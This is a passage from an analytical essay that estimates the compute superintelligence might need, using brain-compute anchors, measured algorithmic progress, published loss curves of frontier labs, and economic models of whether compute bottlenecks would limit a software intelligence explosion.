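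They also disagree about energy. Cannell calculates that fetching every synapse's strength from separate memory chips 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this by storing each strength in the synapse that uses it, and Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits for a machine of its size. Byrnes doubts that this matters much in practice. A computer that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2 an hour, which many employers would gladly pay for a human-level researcher.

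If Cannell is right, one gaming PC can't run anything that closely copies the brain's network. A fundamentally more compact design might avoid this problem, but the brain would not be evidence that such a design works. Cannell's argument is still compatible with the view that existing chips are enough, since 1,000 GPUs is less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### A childhood's worth of training

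The brain also gives a rough figure for training, because people acquire nearly all their skills while running the same hardware. Multiplying Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by the time it takes to grow up and learn a profession, generously rounded to 10^9 seconds or 32 years, gives

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The table shows how the result changes with the estimate of the brain's speed. The last column assumes that the chips at Colossus 2 run at a third of their peak.

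| Brain's FLOP/s | Training FLOP | Compared with known models | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith's low end) | 10^22 | A thirtieth of GPT-3 | 10 seconds |
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 10^23 | A third of GPT-3 | 2 minutes |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 | A twentieth of GPT-4 | 17 minutes |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith's high end) | 10^26 | A fifth of Grok 4 | 28 hours |
| 10^21 (less than 10% likely to fall short) | 10^30 | 2,000 times Grok 4 | 32 years |

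Developers passed 10^24 FLOP years ago, but no model they trained with that much compute could do everything an educated adult can. Ajeya Cotra, who has used such figures to forecast dates, gave a similar reason to distrust the calculation. She noted that it implies a substantial chance that people could have trained a transformative AI with less compute than the largest run of 2019 (about 10^23 FLOP). In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes replies that the scaling laws of artificial networks needn't apply to the brain's learning algorithm, so developers may already have had enough compute and lacked only the algorithm.

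Another explanation is that evolution prepared the brain to learn. A newborn's brain comes with a layout, learning rules and drives that natural selection refined over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10^24 figure doesn't include that process. Most of this inheritance can't be detailed knowledge, because the genome's 750 megabytes are far too few to list the strengths of 10^14 synapses. But good learning rules might be short and still very hard to find. If researchers have to repeat a large part of evolution's search, discovery could take enormous compute even though training takes little, and the people who expect superintelligence to need vast resources would be right for that reason. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error.

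People also learn from much less text. *Hostages* puts the training text of the largest models at about 10^13 words or tokens, while a person hears or reads perhaps 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. At 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime, the brain uses at least 10^15 FLOP per word. A model with 10^12 parameters uses 6×10^12 FLOP per token in training, less than a hundredth as much. Cannell thinks the brain resembles a very large network trained on little data, and that developers train smaller networks on more data because they have plenty of text but little memory.

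Size alone can't explain the difference, at least if today's scaling laws apply. With an exponent of 0.3, cutting the text from 10^13 to 10^9 tokens makes the loss from having too little data about 16 times as large, and adding parameters doesn't reduce that term. Either the brain learns more from each word, or it gets the missing information elsewhere, such as from seeing, touching and experimenting. But people who are blind from birth miss a large part of that other data and still learn to reason as well as anyone else. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a much better learning method exists, though it doesn't show how hard the method is to find. It supports Byrnes, and also those who expect AI researchers to find large software improvements.

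The gap of seven orders of magnitude between humans and AI in the ratio of training to running compute comes from similar arithmetic. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work. For AI, the analyst Holden Karnofsky has put the ratio at several hundred million. Carl Shulman, who has written on the economics of AI, suggests that the human ratio is low because human lives are too short. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2×10^15 tokens at that ratio, and a person taking in ten a second would need about six million years. On this account, human brains are badly undertrained for their size, and an AI with the same network could become far more capable by training for longer. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most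 of the difference, partly because he thinks the brain's real memory is much smaller than its synapse count suggests.

Some of the extra compute also goes toward breadth. A frontier model learns dozens of languages and something about nearly every profession, while the human brain's 10^24 FLOP produces one person who knows one or two of each. Training a model to do only what a single engineer does might therefore take less compute, though nobody knows how to separate an engineer's general reasoning from everything else the model has learned.

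The lifetime figure best supports the view that better software could make existing chips enough. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human childhood, so software efficiency would have to double about nine times before a childhood-sized run could replace it. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the brain shows that those nine doublings are physically possible. If his high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s is right, it shows this for only a little over two doublings.

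### Beyond the best human minds

All these figures are for matching one human brain. Nobody has observed a mind far above the human range, so we can't measure how much computing power one would need. The differences among people suggest that getting from an average mind to an exceptional one takes little extra hardware. Human brains weigh between about 1,000 and 2,000 grams, and the best mathematicians don't have ten times as many neurons as everyone else. A system with the general abilities of an average adult might therefore need only better training or a slightly different design to reach von Neumann's level. Going beyond that level could take more hardware.

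Comparisons with other animals give conflicting evidence about whether larger brains are more intelligent. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', and humans have achieved vastly more, although language and shared culture account for much of the difference. Yet having more neurons evidently doesn't guarantee more intelligence. *Brain Efficiency* notes that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain most associated with reasoning, compared with about 20 billion in humans.

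If tripling the brain's 10^24 FLOP brought another improvement like the one from chimpanzee to human, a superintelligence might take 3×10^24 FLOP to train, or less than an hour on Colossus 2. Greenblatt's factor of 40,000 for the step from skilled human to strongly superhuman ability would instead raise the total to 4×10^28 FLOP, which is 80 times what Grok 4 took and about 16 months of work for Colossus 2. So even someone who knew exactly how much compute the brain uses could be wrong by four orders of magnitude about how much superintelligence needs.

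A developer could also run more human-level minds instead of building a better one. At its peak speed, Colossus 2 could run about three million minds that each needed 10^15 FLOP/s, far more than it could if each needed the 10 GPUs that Cannell allows per brain. But adding more GPUs of the present kind would mostly allow more copies rather than make each one think faster, because the time taken to fetch data from memory would still limit each brain-sized network. Cannell expects large gains in speed only from chips that store and process information in the same place, as synapses do.

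## How much past progress came from compute, ideas and data

The human brain suggests that much better methods are possible, and the history of language models gives some evidence of how quickly people will find them. If models improved mainly because developers used more compute, superintelligence will probably take much more of it. If they improved mainly because of better ideas or better training text, it could take much less. Researchers who have tried to measure each share have found that the biggest ideas helped little without a lot of compute.

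### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compared the value of better software and better hardware for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software were worth about as much as two decades of better hardware.

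Nobody does this with the largest language models, because training an outdated design on a modern budget would cost millions of dollars and produce a bad model. Ho and colleagues used statistics instead. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the passage of time has the same effect as a larger model and more text:

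L = A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the time in years, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of training text. They left out the constant E because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, better methods alone multiply effective compute by e^(g+h) each year, so it doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years. They estimated this doubling time at 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

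At about that rate, methods became roughly 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor had reduced the models' errors. They credited scale with 60 to 95% of the improvement, and with 93% of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3.

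The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Developers also enlarged their models in the same years as they improved their methods, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by a factor of about ten. Formulas in which the exponents α and β changed over time fitted the data nearly as well as the one above. If one of those is right, some of the gains depended on the size of the training run.

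### Ideas that pay only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains by training small models. In one set of experiments, they removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most single improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All the gains since the LSTM multiply to 21.7-fold, but models that combined the improvements were only 7.9 times as efficient, because the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better text, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

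To test whether some improvements become more valuable with scale, they then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how fast the loss fell as compute grew. Transformers with and without a set of improvements made after 2017 followed nearly parallel curves, so those improvements saved about the same share of compute at every size. The LSTM's curve was flatter. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a much lower loss.

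The table shows what happens when Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to a large training budget of 2023, about 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | No |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | |

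The two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, all the ideas together gave only about a 20-fold gain.

When the gain from a new method grows with scale, it can't be divided neatly between ideas and compute. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.08 with an old method and as C^−0.10 with a new one, where C is compute relative to a small scale at which the two do equally well. Matching a new-method run of size C then takes C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25, with the old method, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.25. That factor is 1 at the small scale. Once a developer has increased compute 10,000-fold from there, it is 10, and effective compute has grown 100,000-fold. The last factor of ten is usually credited to algorithms, but it depends on both the new method and the extra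 compute, because the new method would have saved nothing at the original scale.

The measured rate of progress depends on which method researchers use as the baseline. If developers built the same kind of transformer every year and only increased its compute, their method would seem to become about 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, it would keep a constant twofold advantage and show no progress.

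These results favour the view that superintelligence will take a lot of compute. Much of the apparent progress in methods would have stopped if compute had stopped growing, and a small group could easily discard an idea that works only in large runs because it failed in small ones. But one new idea, the transformer, helped developers with large budgets as much as hundreds of times more compute would have. Another change of that size could bring superintelligence much closer for anyone with a big cluster.

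The total of 3,360 is uncertain. It extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters to compute budgets suited to a model with about 10 billion, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it considerably. Developers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well, and nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might have kept up with transformers at larger scales.

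### Better training text

Ho and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better methods from that of better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by combining methods and text from different years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a later open model. The oldest collection has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The most recent ones draw on the whole web and use methods such as training a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

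Patel and Han trained models on many combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't fairly compare losses between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvement in text raised efficiency 12-fold, and six years of improvement in recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly depended on each other. Together they give about a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year, and better text accounts for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

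The split could be very different in the largest runs. Training Grok 4 took 50 million times as much compute as training the biggest models in this experiment. In runs of that size, the signals that adjust the parameters can grow far too large or shrink to almost nothing, and memory can run out. Patel and Han think the main value of better recipes has been to make such runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for a large model, which has room to learn from almost anything. Strict selection can even do harm, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times.

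The experiment is good evidence that better text drove much of the progress in small public models. How much more it can improve the largest models depends on how much of it developers can get. They can't keep improving their selection from the same web pages indefinitely, and Patel and Han didn't test whether text written by models can provide more. If it can, developers will be using compute to produce data. Greenblatt has pointed out that data work suits automated researchers, because they can try a change and train a model to see whether it helped.

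A result from a small company suggests that large gains are still available. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its model matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. (A base model has finished pretraining but had no later training.) The run took 1.6×10^23 FLOP, half of what GPT-3 took, and cost about $500,000. The gain came from dozens of changes to the model's design, training method and data. Many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for large ones, so Magic tests each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute and keeps it only if the trend suggests it will help at scale.

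Magic chose the test texts, and the gain over DeepSeek's model ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The company also gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sport. Even if the true gain is only tenfold, it is far more than the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a collection of modest improvements would produce. But finding the recipe took much more compute than using it. Two of Magic's earlier full-scale models together used 36 times as much compute as the run that matched DeepSeek's model.

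### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

The companies with the largest clusters reveal much less about their methods, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models. In Cotra and Denain's fit, the loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the factor is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

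OpenAI plotted the losses against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the improvement came from bigger runs. Without it, outsiders can only work out what is possible. OpenAI's loss went from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Suppose that both exponents of the scaling law are 0.3, so that the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.15. The effective compute needed then depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable:

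| Unavoidable loss | Effective compute compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times |
| 0.6 | 82 times |

If the unavoidable loss is 0.5, a run slightly smaller than Grok 4's could have reached 0.76 using GPT-4's methods. But if the exponents were half as large, we would have to square all three figures, and compute alone would be a much less plausible explanation.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements by human researchers, and then used chips it already had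 for several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates suggest its largest runs take three to four months, which would fit the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

The overall rate of improvement is consistent with OpenAI having fallen behind its own trend and then caught up. From GPT-4 to the mathematical model, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice the 0.022 a year of the slow period and less than a third of the 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI had already shown that a bigger model could lower the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

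New methods probably contributed too. Magic found large improvements in pretraining between late 2024 and September 2026 with far fewer people and chips than OpenAI, so OpenAI could well have found some too. Stored-up research also counts as progress in methods, and we can't tell from the losses whether OpenAI made its discoveries in 2024 or 2026.

Help from AI is a weaker explanation for the start of the acceleration. If a large training run takes at least three months, OpenAI must have settled the methods behind its first much-improved model by the very beginning of 2026. Anthropic estimates that AI led less than 1% of the company's research and development as late as February. OpenAI may have been ahead of Anthropic, and AI can speed up research without leading it, so some effect is possible. AI could also have contributed more to the later models. If so, the loss should keep falling quickly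 after OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and idle chips, whereas gw's explanation implies that the decline will slow.

Part of the change could be a measurement artefact, as Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That could hide some progress around 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden. The tokenizer change can't easily explain why the loss fell so far after GPT-5.2, unless OpenAI changed something else.

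Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the speed-up is purely an artefact. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they run from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports the idea that OpenAI had more catching up to do, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up as well. Better methods, more compute or help from AI may therefore have affected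 both companies.

### What loss leaves out

A model's pretraining loss can't reflect anything it learns later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this as a drawback of OpenAI's proposal to base voluntary limits on loss. OpenAI's own models show how much it can miss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and figures for two more models, and identifies the scores as AECI, Anthropic's variant of Epoch AI's capability index:

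| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each token of an attempt takes two FLOP per parameter to write and about six more to learn from. Suppose a model with 10^12 parameters makes 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each at a million problems. It writes about 1.3×10^12 tokens, so this stage takes about 10^25 FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the 1.2×10^26 FLOP such a model might use in pretraining, and none of it affects the pretraining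 loss.

A reasoning model also needs more compute each time someone uses it. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, where an earlier model would have written 200 tokens in all, each answer takes about a hundred times as much inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though with much higher running costs.

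Pretraining still affects how well reinforcement learning works. After a short stage of reinforcement learning, a Magic model solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with the same recipe and ten times the pretraining compute solved 72%. On an easier competition, the larger model scored above 90% after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. A later stage that uses little compute can therefore seem responsible for an ability that also depended on a great deal of pretraining.

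This may also explain why neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a sudden change in early 2026 matching the fall in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Improvement in that skill can raise test scores while the loss stays nearly the same, and models can write at length in the tests behind both indices. According to Techkoll, the researchers add that OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between this skill and their pretraining. If progress came mostly from better reasoning until 2025 and mostly from better pretraining in 2026, the scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis. A lower loss on OpenAI's code may also add less to general ability than the size of the fall suggests.

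Developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it was a small part of the total. Once it is as large as pretraining, it can only grow about as fast as their total compute. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore be a one-off gain. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a related argument in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), in a comment added after METR's report on Anthropic. OpenAI's scores began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People credited the second speedup to AI agents that help with research, but nobody had explained the first that way, because agents were then too weak. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning about a year later than OpenAI did.

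If so, METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is much too high. METR's staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, which is a reason to give their guess some weight. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether the gains depend on rising running costs

If reasoning models do better mainly by writing more, progress could stop when the extra text costs too much. Ord has argued that the hourly cost of running some models is already close to that of a human worker. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that on three of four measures, scores rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others, on top of an initial jump. The causes of the faster growth are hard to separate because developers increased inference compute, expanded reinforcement learning and introduced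 long reasoning within the same few months.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The lack of acceleration is what one would expect if the gains on the other measures depended on large compute budgets for running the models. Another explanation from Epoch AI is that reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on this kind of task. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other work may have been slower.

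Redwood Research takes the more optimistic view in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A reader of the article suggested comparing how fast running costs double with how fast the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles. That length has doubled about every 131 days, which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. A model that completes tasks seven times as long can cost seven times as much to run per task and still be as cheap relative to the human labour it replaces. The gains would be unsustainable only if costs rose faster than task length for long.

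High running costs could restrict the first superintelligence to a few copies in the largest data centres, but probably not for long, because the price of running a model falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of at least nine each year. At that rate, if the first system to reach some ability costs a hundred times too much for ordinary use, that ability would become affordable in about two years.

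## Whether AI research can speed up without more compute for experiments

A software-only intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate while the supply of chips stays about the same. But researchers can rarely work out in advance which changes will improve a model, so they have to run tests, which use chips. Millions of AI researchers could think of new methods far faster than a company could try them, so most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

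Better planning would shorten the queue of experiments for a while, because AI researchers could discard weak ideas early and learn more from each trial. Once they had made every experiment as informative as possible, the number they could run would limit progress. Improvements also get harder to find, so each would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow however many researchers there were. When this happens depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

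### The ceiling on progress

Economists have a standard formula for an activity that needs two inputs:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In AI research, F is the total research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three are multiples of their present levels, so they start at 1. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the start. ρ determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

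If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the inputs are substitutes. Enough researchers could then speed up progress without limit on the same chips. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and there is a ceiling. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

F = γ^(1/ρ) × K

With K fixed at 1 and γ at 0.5, a ρ of −0.2 would limit research to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its current speed. A ρ of −1 would limit it to 0.5^(−1), or twice its current speed. The table shows how quickly research would approach these limits.

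| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends on γ, which should roughly equal compute's share of research spending if companies spend sensibly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to under 8.

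Diminishing returns make the requirement stricter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.5, this threshold is 2, because doubling the labour raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.4. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, slightly below this threshold.

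If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. Progress could still speed up greatly for a while with a low σ. At 32 times the present pace, researchers would make a year's progress in 11 days, at least until ideas became harder to find.

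### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, and looked at how the companies responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per employee:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

Here K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and c the price of compute. The more strongly companies respond to a change in relative prices, the higher σ must be.

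This gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

But researchers may need larger experiments as the models they want to improve get larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They calculated this by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the company's models that year, then multiplying by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically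 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would not speed up research unless the number of near-frontier experiments also increased.

The answers differ because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

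The data are weak because companies rarely publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, making the ratio nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

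The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute undermines the estimate of zero most. It implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Once the calculation allows for training compute, only headcount is left to explain, so a σ near zero mainly means that headcount didn't respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

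They also point out a problem with the higher estimate. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it changed σ greatly. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the two share errors.

The higher estimate is fairly unstable as well. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would make labour and compute complements. With γ at 0.5, the 0.89 estimate implies a ceiling of about 325 times the present pace. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The study shows clearly that the answer depends on whether researchers need near-frontier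 experiments, but it provides little evidence on whether they do.

### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson reviews other estimates, from outside AI, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He finds values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace. Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ceiling of about six, to argue that a software explosion could end before efficiency improved tenfold.

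Davidson counts a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware, as an explosion. At the current pace, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, that much growth would take a little over six years. An explosion would require progress to average more than six times that pace. If σ is the same as in manufacturing, progress couldn't be that fast, even if ideas never got harder to find.

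But manufacturing may be a poor guide. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could be smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Those are only guesses, but they suggest that researchers with better ideas could make much more progress with the same chips.

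Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because a factory can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but people eventually find ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The comparison is imperfect because a factory can buy different machines when it reorganises, whereas AI researchers in a software-only explosion would have to keep the same chips.

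Davidson also replies that when training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would then grow throughout the explosion, even with a fixed number of chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that better methods don't increase the number of those.

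Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. Davidson also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs have grown much faster than the stock of chips, leaving the world able to run fewer near-frontier experiments.

The historical point is good evidence against a σ near zero, unless researchers a decade ago could run far more near-frontier experiments than they had use for. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because training compute and the number of researchers both grew quickly in those years. Extrapolating from small runs is clearly possible to some extent, as Magic's results suggest. But an idea like the transformer shows most of its value only at scale, and AI researchers would have to become much better at seeing that value in small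 runs.

They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better training data or better tools for using finished models. Davidson argues that a shortage of compute prevents an explosion only if it blocks every such route. Some of these routes offer only limited gains. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, even perfect code can only double its speed.

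Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, bottlenecks matter mostly in the later stages. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes 10 to 32 times as fast, but with 100,000 times the labour, the range is 20 to 316. Davidson tentatively puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40%. He bases the range for ρ largely on his view, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

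### Methods that work best in larger runs

Even if labour could replace experiments, a fixed supply of chips might still slow progress, because scale-dependent algorithms show their full value only in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Suppose the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it, and four times as efficient once developers have scaled up their runs a thousandfold. Someone who credits the whole fourfold gain to research will overestimate what research can achieve without more chips.

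The size of the error depends on how often companies compare their methods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the usual calculation of the gain is

10^26 / (3×10^25) ≈ 3.3

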